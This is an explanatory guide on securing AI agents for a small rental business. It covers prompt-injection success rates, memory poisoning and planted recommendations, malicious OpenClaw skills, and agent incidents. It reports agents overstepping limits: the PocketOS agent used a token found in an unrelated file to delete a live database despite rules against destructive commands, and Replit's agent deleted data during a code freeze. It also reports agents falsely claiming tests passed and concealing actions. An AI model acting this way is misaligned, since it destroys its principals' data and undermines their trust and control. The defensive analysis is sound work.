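An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. It means little unless the vendor also describes the attackers, because a model that resists one type of attacker may still be vulnerable to another. Nasr and colleagues found human attackers more effective than automated ones, but OpenAI later found the reverse. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

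The number of attempts matters just as much. The blog SuperAlign reproduces Anthropic's figures for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a computer desktop. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. Even a very good result for coding is therefore a poor guide to the safety of an agent that uses websites.

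A buyer should also ask whether the attackers could adapt to the defence. One clue is when they wrote the attacks, since attacks written before a model existed can't have been tailored to it.

Tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke came with a test in which the attacker only had to make the model produce a certain phrase. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if a program could confirm the harm from what the agent had done, for instance by finding that it had exposed a password.

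Under Feng and colleagues' strict standard, an average of 93.9% of attacks succeeded against four agent products, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. In those tests, the attacker both wrote the user's messages and planted text in what the tools returned. Only the two owners give the rental agent its orders, so the figure doesn't apply to them unless they leave its gateway open to the internet.

Vendors don't always publish enough to answer these questions. When VentureBeat compared three developers, only one had published results for different numbers of attempts, or results with and without safeguards.

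### Figures for recent models

The figures below come from system cards, the developers' own reports on their models. Opus 4.6 is the oldest model in the table, and its row mainly shows how much the number of tries matters.

| Model and test | Attacks | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | Automated | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's test | 1,810 attacks from earlier contests | 15 | 8.5% |
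| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's test | The same attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop, no extra safeguards | Automated | 1, then 200 | 17.8%, then 78.6% |

The first row is the most favorable to OpenAI. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 3.77% of the time in the same test, about 18 times the new model's rate. But OpenAI used GPT-Red to both train and test the new model, and a model should do well against the type of attacker it was trained against.

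The second row draws on public contests run by Gray Swan, an outside security firm, in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such contest, in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The attacks in the table date from contests in the first months of 2026, before OpenAI released Astra in September. Nobody had adapted them to Astra, so an attacker who did might achieve a success rate above 8.5%. The comparison with Sol is still encouraging, because both models faced the same attacks.

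Digital Applied (2026) took its 0.41% figure for Anthropic from the Fable 5 system card, which gives 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Each scenario involved 200 attempts, so if 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeed, the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeds could be much higher. In June 2026, before Astra came out, Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, Fable 5's sister model, had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

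In a test from outside Google, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that 24.6% of attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. That model is old, so the result is weak evidence about Google's current ones. Robustness has changed so much between versions that a buyer should look for figures on the exact model the agent will use.

### From one exposure to a hundred

Even a low attack success rate can create a high risk when an agent reads many hostile messages. If it reads 100, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that it resists them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent exposures, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Astra's 0.21%, the result is about 19% for 100 exposures and 88% for 1,000.

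An exposure here means a real attack that the agent reads, and most emails are not attacks. The rental business might get thousands of messages a year with few or no attacks among them. The owners can only guess at *n*, though they can look up a rough value for *p*.

Real exposures aren't independent either. The same model processes every message, so wording that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, where 1% of wordings always work and the rest never do, someone who picks one at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. The figures for Opus 4.6 lie between this extreme and full independence. If the attempts against it had been independent, a success rate of 17.8% per try would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries, but it took up to 200. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack, while in others almost every attempt failed.

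Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. An attacker who learns from failure has a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first. Wording that works on one agent can work on every agent that uses the same model, so many customers may suffer losses in the same week. The 63% shows how fast a small rate adds up, but it isn't a reliable forecast.

### Can anyone solve the problem?

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection might never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. That month OpenAI updated its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, after finding a new class of attacks in its own testing. It also said the threat was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The large improvements of 2026 are consistent with both warnings, since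 even Astra's rate isn't zero.

Supporters of secure-by-design systems don't expect a perfectly resistant model either. Lu and colleagues assume that something an agent reads will eventually turn it malicious, so they build the surrounding software to contain it. On this view, people can largely solve the problem with current models by keeping commands separate from data, as they did with databases. The Frontier Model Forum supports part of this argument, regarding CaMeL's protection as a firm guarantee because the interpreter enforces the rules without having to detect an attack.

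Much of the disagreement is about which tasks the agent should do. If the owners can say in advance what should happen, a design like CaMeL can come close to solving the problem. It still depends on correct rules and sound software, and Lu and colleagues admit that no software is free of flaws. Agents also complete fewer tasks under this design, but that loss may shrink as models improve, since it was smaller for the strongest models.

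But the rental agent has to act on guests' requests. A good design could prevent guests' emails from ever triggering a payment, but the agent still could not tell whether a cancellation request came from the guest or a thief.

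## Checking what the agent remembers and which add-ons it uses

An injected instruction usually stops working when the run ends, because the email or web page that contained it drops out of the text the model reads. But if the agent writes the instruction into memory, the instruction can keep working for months. A malicious add-on can last just as long, because the harness loads the add-on's instructions each time the agent uses it. The rental owners should check the agent's memory and add-ons from time to time, even when its accounts and tools haven't changed.

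### How memory works

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes short-term from long-term memory. Short-term memory holds the current conversation in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Long-term memory is stored in files or a database outside the model. OpenClaw can recall exchanges from weeks or months earlier, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*.

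Long-term memory generally works like this:

1. The agent writes a note, either because the user asks for one or because the model judges that something will be useful later. Microsoft (2026) gives examples such as the user's preferred style, key contacts and rules about how to reply.
2. The harness stores the note. This can be untidy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that OpenClaw kept what it learned in six forms, including new text files, logs, changes to code and changes to its skills.
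3. In a later session, the harness retrieves the note. It can load a short file whole, but a large collection needs a search. A common method turns each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists, and does the same with the new task. For two lists *a* and *b*, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The closest notes join the text that the model reads.
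4. When a conversation or a file grows too long, the model condenses it, and the summary takes the place of the original. A summary can lose a safety instruction. It can also lose the words that showed who had said something.

Suppose a guest falsely writes that returning guests always get free late checkout, and the agent saves the note "returning guests: free late checkout". In March another guest asks about checkout times. The agent's search finds the note because its meaning is close to the question, and the agent lets the guest stay free for the half day when the owners had booked the cleaner. By then the owners may have deleted the email that the note came from.

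The guest's claim also gains authority when the agent saves it. It arrived in an email from a stranger, which developers train models to treat with some suspicion, but the agent now reads it as one of its own notes. Microsoft warns that an assistant treats such entries as its user's real preferences. Saved text could also undermine a design like CaMeL, which hides emails from the model that plans the agent's actions. If that model reads a memory file containing text from emails, a stranger's words still reach it later. The software therefore also has to track where data in memory came from.

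### Planted memories and leaked memories

A stranger can plant a false memory in an agent, as the guest did, or extract private information from its existing memories. *SeClaw* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on both. In 2024 one group built AgentPoison, an attack that alters an agent's memory so that a particular trigger retrieves a harmful entry. The agent behaves normally until the trigger appears, so an owner who tests it with a few ordinary questions would probably notice nothing. In 2025 another group showed that carefully worded requests could extract sensitive information from an agent's memory.

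Leaks are a particular problem because memory mixes information from different accounts. The rental owners may have removed the door codes from the bookings database so that a successful injection wouldn't expose them. If an owner later mentions a code to the agent, the agent may save it, and anyone who can steer the agent could again get the code.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses also have a reason to plant memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to place lasting promotional messages in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products.

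The links typically sat behind a button that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive versions added whole passages of advertising copy. Website owners can create such buttons with free software, which its makers promote as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

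These requests reach the assistant as if the user had typed them. A defence that treats only emails and web pages as untrusted would therefore miss them.

The figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and its own Copilot no longer shows some of the behaviour that people reported earlier. But a search of links in email misses most buttons on websites, so the number of companies doing this is presumably well above 31.

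A company that plants a recommendation only needs the assistant to mention it a little more often, whereas a thief has to get money or data out before anyone notices. The victim of a planted recommendation may never discover a loss. If one of the rental owners clicks such a button on a cleaning firm's blog, the agent might suggest that firm for every job and pay it $20 more each time. Sellers can also try to influence an agent while it shops, but a planted memory may be in place weeks before there is anything to buy.

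### Memories that drift with no attacker

Memory can make an agent worse even if nobody interferes with it. An agent that learns from experience saves the actions that earned good feedback and repeats them in similar situations. Customers like refunds, for example, so it may learn to offer refunds that nobody authorised.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 11 models with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a list of past actions, the feedback on them and a new request. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the response was unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses at all. For the other ten models, the average rates of unsafe responses were:

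| Field | Without memories | With memories | With memories and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 53% | 89% | 59% |
| Customer service | 1% | 98% | 88% |
| Medicine | 0% | 70% | 61% |
| Finance | 1% | 35% | 26% |

Memory made the largest difference in customer service, the setting closest to the rental agent's work. In sales, the models often behaved badly before they had any memories, so memory accounts for only part of the rate of bad behavior there.

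The reminder, an added instruction to the model, helped in some cases but not others. In sales, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 100% to zero and Gemini 3 Pro's from 90% to zero, but the rates of two other models rose from 80% to 100%. In customer service, GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. An owner who sees a reminder stop one bad habit therefore can't assume that it has stopped another.

The experiment shows that most of the models readily followed a bad precedent once it was in their memory. The rates don't measure how often agents drift in normal use, because the researchers designed the histories to make a shortcut tempting. Each field had only about ten cases, so a single case moves a model's rate there by about ten points. All the models date from January 2026 or earlier.

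Agents can save tools as well as notes. In 25 further tests, an agent wrote a tool for one task, stored it, and then faced a similar but more sensitive task. For example, a tool that publishes a price list would do harm if the agent used it to publish a guest list. Depending on the model, the agents reused a stored tool with unsafe results in 24% to 56% of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 40%, despite its perfect record with memories. A reminder that stored tools might be unsafe changed little for most models.

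The same reminder worked better against code from strangers, at least for some models. In 371 tests, agents searched GitHub for useful software and came across projects that contained malicious code. Without the reminder, the models used the code in 82% to 95% of tests. With it, the rate fell to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and to 21% for GPT-5.2, but three models still used the code more than 80% of the time. An agent allowed to install software on its own can therefore install a malicious add-on that its owner never chose.

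### What an add-on inherits

An OpenClaw skill is a folder of written instructions, often with code. Users download skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, where companies, hobbyists and anonymous accounts publish them. Security specialists call this a supply chain because the user depends on everyone who handled the software, including the author, the registry and any website from which the skill fetches more material.

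A skill runs with the agent's own tools and data, as OpenClaw explains in a post about the registry's security. A phone app, by contrast, usually has to ask for access to the camera or contacts. A weather skill needs little more than a place name and an internet connection, but on the rental owners' machine it would also have access to the inbox and the payment card. The security firm Koi found a supposed weather skill that read the file containing the agent's credentials and sent it to an outside address.

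Add-ons can also be dangerous because their developers were careless. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283, or about 7%, with critical flaws that exposed credentials. These flaws may have been accidental, but thieves can still use the exposed credentials.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

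In early 2026 Chang, Narajala and Habler, of the network company Cisco, ran a skill named "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. The skill instructed the agent to send data, without asking the user, to a server that the skill's author controlled, and OpenClaw did so. Cisco's scanner reported nine security problems in the skill, two of them critical. The article describing this test also announced the scanner, so Cisco had an interest in a striking result, but the data theft did not depend on the scanner's ratings.

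Someone had inflated the skill's ranking to first place in the registry, so a careful user who picked only the most popular skills would have been more likely to install it.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The audit found 341 malicious skills, about 12%, with 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, or roughly 8%. Some of the malicious skills were advertised as connecting the agent to Gmail and Google Calendar or to WhatsApp, which a small business might well want, and a few were advertised as security scanners.

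The percentages reflect how many malicious skills a few publishers uploaded more than the danger of a typical download. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* mentions one account that published over 300 skills, all containing malware. Those skills count toward the percentages even if nobody installs them. A user who installs one well-known skill from its real maker faces a risk much smaller than 8%, but someone who searches the registry for "Google Workspace" and takes the first result might face a larger risk.

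OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, check every skill when it is published. A language model also examines the whole package and summarises what the code does. The registry then approves skills that look harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones, and it repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw concedes that this "is not a silver bullet", since a skill can include plain-language instructions for the agent to do something harmful, which contain no virus to detect.

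Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at what still got through between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could download. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs. Another contained a file so large that scanners skipped it, and one got agents to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that enriched its operator.

The fifth, money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks, brokers and money transfers. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of around 60 products from its publisher's website, and it instructed the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list without updating the skill. The user would have seen what looked like expert advice, so the skill had much the same effect as a planted recommendation.

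OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would help with the screening. Five is far fewer than the hundreds in February, though Unit 42 doesn't claim to have found every malicious skill. Copies of deleted skills may also remain available. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found that skills OpenClaw had removed from the registry were still in the registry's public copy on GitHub, from which many people download.

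### The exposed Moltbook database

An honest service can also put the agents that connect to it at risk. Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment, opened on 28 January 2026, and most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Moltbook's founder had an AI assistant write all the code. Three days after the launch, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the forum's database.

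Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Each token let its holder act as an agent on the site. Some of the conversations included keys for other services, such as OpenAI's. An agent could therefore have leaked its owner's keys by sending them in a message, even if the owner had never given them to Moltbook.

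Strangers could also rewrite any post. Thousands of agents read these posts, so one edit could have exposed many of them to an injected instruction, which some might have saved to memory. Moltbook closed the last gap within about three hours of Wiz's report. Wiz found the problem during a security review and deleted the data it had accessed, so these figures describe what an attacker could have taken.

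An agent can use a forum without becoming easier to attack. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use the forum Moltbook for 48 hours, and some rewrote the file that holds their own basic instructions. The researchers gave one agent's revised file to four models and tried 30 injection attacks on each. The attack success rate fell for all four, perhaps because many popular posts were about security. It fell from 53% to 33% for one model, but for two others the change amounted to a single attack. Still, the owners of the agents that rewrote their files had basic instructions they hadn't written, and different posts might have led to worse ones.

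### What the usual checks miss

Microsoft advises users to look through the assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing everything after clicking a dubious link. Reviewing the memories takes little effort, and it would catch an entry that praises an unfamiliar company. It works less well against entries that look ordinary. An entry such as "Returning guests: free late checkout" could easily be a real policy, and two owners may each assume the other agreed to it. With OpenClaw, the memory file is only one of the places to check. Clearing everything also deletes useful notes.

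Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain its recommendations and provide references. The references are worth checking, but the explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason for a recommendation even when a planted memory caused it.

Recording the source and date of every memory lets an owner who discovers one false note delete everything from the same sender. It also lets the harness treat notes based on strangers' mail as untrusted. But the record is easily lost when the agent merges several notes into a summary. If the user clicks a summary button that hides a prompt, the record would wrongly name the user as the source. Records also do little to prevent drift, because an agent can develop a bad habit from accurate notes on its own experience.

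An owner can pin an add-on's version, which means keeping a copy that someone has checked and refusing automatic updates. People who had pinned an earlier version of the coding agent Cline would have avoided the unauthorised release that installed OpenClaw on users' machines. Pinning would not have helped with money-radar, because it loaded its product list from the publisher's website each time. Pinning also delays security fixes, so the owner has to review and install updates by hand now and then.

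Removing unused add-ons takes away access that brings no benefit, but it doesn't undo what an add-on has already done. Unit 42 reports that some early malicious skills set up scheduled jobs that kept running after the user removed the skill. Notes the add-on wrote may remain in the agent's memory, and a thief can keep using passwords the add-on copied. After removing a suspicious add-on, the owner should look for scheduled jobs, check the memory and change every password the agent could reach.

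Unit 42 recommends reading an add-on's files line by line and comparing its network traffic with its documentation. That would have exposed money-radar, but it takes skills and time that few small businesses have. For them, the realistic alternative is to install very few add-ons.

### The rental business's memory and add-ons

The owners probably need only two add-ons, one for the calendar and one for the bookings database. They should get each one through a link on the website of the company that runs the service, not by searching the registry. They can delete any skills the agent has collected for restaurant tips and local weather, since guests can look those up themselves. They should also turn off the agent's ability to install skills, or at least require a password that the agent doesn't have.

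The owners' policies on refunds, discounts and late checkout belong in a file that the agent can read but not change. File permissions can enforce this. The agent can keep its notes about guests in a second file, with a date, a booking number and the source email for each note. If the owners delete these notes a week after each stay, a false note can't affect the business for long.

Drift needs a different precaution, because the agent may start to depart from the policies even if the file hasn't changed. Once a month, one owner could compare the refunds and discounts the agent gave with the written policy, and get a competing quote for any cleaner or plumber it keeps recommending. This might take half an hour. The owners will also have to edit the policy file themselves when they change a policy, and returning guests will have to repeat details such as a feather allergy.

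## Estimating how often the agent fails with no attacker involved

Even if nobody attacks the rental agent and its memory and add-ons are sound, it can cancel the wrong booking or delete a file the owners need. Such a mistake is called an unforced error, meaning a harmful action that no attacker caused. Public collections of incidents give the owners a good idea of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. Tests measure how often agents fail, but usually on tasks unlike the owners' own.

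### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened a little over 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it found that a login didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that stores a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do that it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also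 delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live data. Railway did so in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so they seemed to be gone too. The most recent other copy was three months old. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

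On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. PocketOS worked with large gaps in its records for about three days but seems to have lost little or nothing permanently.

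Crane had asked the agent why it did this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this answer a confession, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The answer does suggest that the agent had access to the rules but broke them anyway.

### Which single change would have prevented it

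PocketOS had already taken two of the obvious precautions. It used one of the most capable models on sale, and it had instructed the agent in its project rules not to run destructive commands.

The next possible safeguard is a narrower token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all carry full powers, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Both are partly right. Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, and one that covered only staging would have protected the live data. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing web domains, presumably those of its live service. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, and he doesn't mention any that would allow domain changes but forbid deletions.

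The best candidate is a delay before deletion takes effect. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion. Requests from programs skipped this delay. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a delay would have limited the damage to a brief interruption. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs.

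A case from eleven days earlier supports this choice. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's help forum, a customer describes trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one with the same kind of request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A narrower token would probably not have helped this customer, who meant to delete a volume and needed permission to do it, but a delay would have helped both customers.

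Such a delay protects only against the deletion of a whole volume. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had lost data from a database whose volume still existed, and asked Railway to recover it as it had for PocketOS. The reply was that the scenarios were very different. An agent that can edit the rental owners' bookings could also empty the database without deleting the volume.

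Crane also could not have added the delay himself. The most effective change within his control was to keep the token out of any file the agent could read. The rental owners can likewise search the agent's machine for forgotten logins. They could also be harmed by a supplier's agent, as PocketOS's customers were when they lost their bookings through an agent they had never used, at a supplier they had no reason to doubt.

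### Replit, MoltMatch and similar cases

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to the business SaaStr. AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* records that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. As at PocketOS, the agent had the access it needed to do this even though its instructions forbade it.

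In a different kind of error, an OpenClaw agent reportedly made a profile for its user on the dating site MoltMatch without being asked. Backups or delayed deletion would not have helped, because the harm came from what other people could see. The rental agent could similarly advertise the flat on a new booking site at a price the owners never chose.

Agents running newer models have continued to delete data, including in three reported cases where the user hadn't asked for anything that sounded dangerous. The AI Incident Database lists reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory, and that Claude Opus 5 reset a live database while changing its structure. Another agent, Claude Cowork, reportedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop.

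### What the incident collections count

Several groups now collect such cases. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records for Cyera, a data security vendor. They drew on the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online forums. They sorted the records with help from Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand.

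For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for cases that had never reached the news. It started with 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a shared chat. A cheap model reduced these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system had acted against its user's wishes or concealed something. Keeping posts that scored 5 or higher and removing duplicates and laboratory experiments left 698 incidents.

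The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI system, and its editors extend the rules for accepting reports as new kinds of case appear. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, counts 30 incidents in the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which covers only agents, and mentions deletions, break-ins, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls.

| Collection | What it counts | Period | Count |
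|---|---|---|---|
| Cyera | Damage by agents that matters to companies | September 2023 to May 2026 | 344, including 188 with no attacker |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Apparent disobedience or concealment in posts on X | October 2025 to March 2026 | 698 |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | Incidents involving autonomous agents | 2022 to early October 2026 | 30 |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm from any AI system | Up to late November 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1846 |

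The counts differ mainly because the collections count different things. The 698 incidents from X are not a reliable measure of unforced errors, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their model to exclude ordinary mistakes and to treat unclear cases as mistakes. The study would leave out a case where the rental agent accidentally paid a plumber twice, but it could include one where an agent ignored an instruction without causing any damage. About three quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility.

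The scoring was fairly consistent. On 52 test posts, the model's agreement with the researchers' joint verdict was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. But neither the model nor the experts could be sure that a screenshot was genuine.

Cyera's count of 188 incidents is closer to what the owners want, but it is less exact than it looks. The report's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some of the cases are also doubtful examples of damage by an agent. In one, customer records from a Sears chatbot were exposed because of a mistake in the setup, which let anyone open the database, rather than because of anything the chatbot did.

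The collections overlap, so their totals can't be added together. Cyera used the AI Incident Database as a source and took one example from a report on scheming. The collections also differ in what they count as one incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, treats the entire London study of nearly 700 cases as a single incident.

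Entries can also go out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes the case as a 30-hour outage with significant data loss and doesn't mention the recovery. The 30 hours probably come from Crane's post, which gives that figure as the time since the deletion. Cyera's report also says that PocketOS permanently lost some data, which conflicts with Railway's account.

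### Why none of this gives a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and nobody outside the providers knows how many runs there were. The 188 failures would be about one in 53,000 runs if the agents that Cyera's sources could have noticed made 10 million runs, and about one in 53 million if they made 10 billion. Both run counts are guesses, and both are consistent with the report.

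Deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. That rate can be calculated because airlines know how far they fly their passengers. There is no equivalent public measure of how much agents are used, so even a perfect list of their accidents would not be enough to calculate how often they fail.

The lists are also biased, because people choose what to report. They are more likely to report an agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds than one that booked a cleaner for the wrong day. Companies have reasons to keep leaks quiet, and Halamish and Tokarev think they see only a fraction of the cases. Enkrypt AI, another vendor, warns that the counts in its *Agent Incident Registry* "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The registry separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations, but it offers no failure rates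 either.

For the same reason, rising counts don't show that agents are getting worse. The London study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, 4.9 times as many, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reasonably conclude that the rise isn't just due to more talk about the subject. But people also started using many more agents in those months, as OpenClaw went from having a few users to being widely popular, so the number of incidents could have risen this much even if each run had become safer.

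The collections are more useful as lists of things to check. Deletions make up 65 of Cyera's cases, more than any other kind of direct damage, although they are easy to notice. The damage was hidden in 23 cases, for example because an agent invented records or reported that tests had passed when the code didn't work. Another 19 cases involved money. One coding agent kept retrying a task and spent $4,200 in three hours. A user who asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position reported that it had moved nearly the whole balance, about 1,446 digital dollars, to another account.

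Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reports of agent incidents lack the detail needed to find the causes, and that investigators need structured information such as the user's prompts. The PocketOS incident is unusually well documented because both the customer and the host published long accounts.

### Average success and success every time

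In tests, the number of runs is known because the tester sets it. Testers usually report an average success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate doesn't show whether an agent that handled a request correctly today will do so again tomorrow, which owners care about a great deal.

Two booking agents could both succeed 90% of the time across ten equally common kinds of request. One might always fail at one kind, such as stays that run over New Year, and always succeed at the other nine. Its owner could work with it by booking those stays themselves. The other might fail one time in ten at every kind, so its owner would have to check every booking.

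To tell these agents apart, a tester can repeat each task *k* times and count it only if every attempt succeeds. Researchers write this as pass^*k*. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability *p*ᵏ. With eight attempts, the first agent still scores 90%, because it never fails its nine good tasks. The second scores 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A similar-looking measure, pass@*k*, counts a task if at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds, so the second agent scores almost 100%. Pass@*k* suits someone who can try several times and keep the best result, but not someone whose agent sends its first result to a guest.

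### What researchers have measured

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. It took its idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured it in twelve ways under four headings. Average success rose quickly over the 24 months, but reliability improved only a little, and the leading developers' models were all at a similar level.

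Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. The outcome score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall outcome score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. The score is designed not to measure how good the agent is, so it makes sense only alongside the success rate.

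Robustness is how well an agent copes with small changes that shouldn't matter. To measure it, the researchers reworded requests, rearranged data and made tools fail, then divided the success rate under these conditions by the normal success rate. An agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" would score badly, which matters because people rarely all use the same words.

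Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main measure is based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 points, while one that is 50% confident and wrong loses 0.25. If the rental agent's confidence matched its results well, the owners could let it act when it is confident and have it ask them when it isn't. Rabanser and colleagues say predictability and consistency need the most work.

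The score for safety, the last heading, is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the consequences when it does. An agent that behaves perfectly 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% scores 0.99, which looks excellent, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also points out that averages can mislead, because most failures by agents do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Suppose the rental agent makes 100 errors, of which 99 cost $20 each and one costs $20,000. The average is about $220, which is far from the cost of any single error. For agents that act or keep memories, the review also considers whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can keep control of them.

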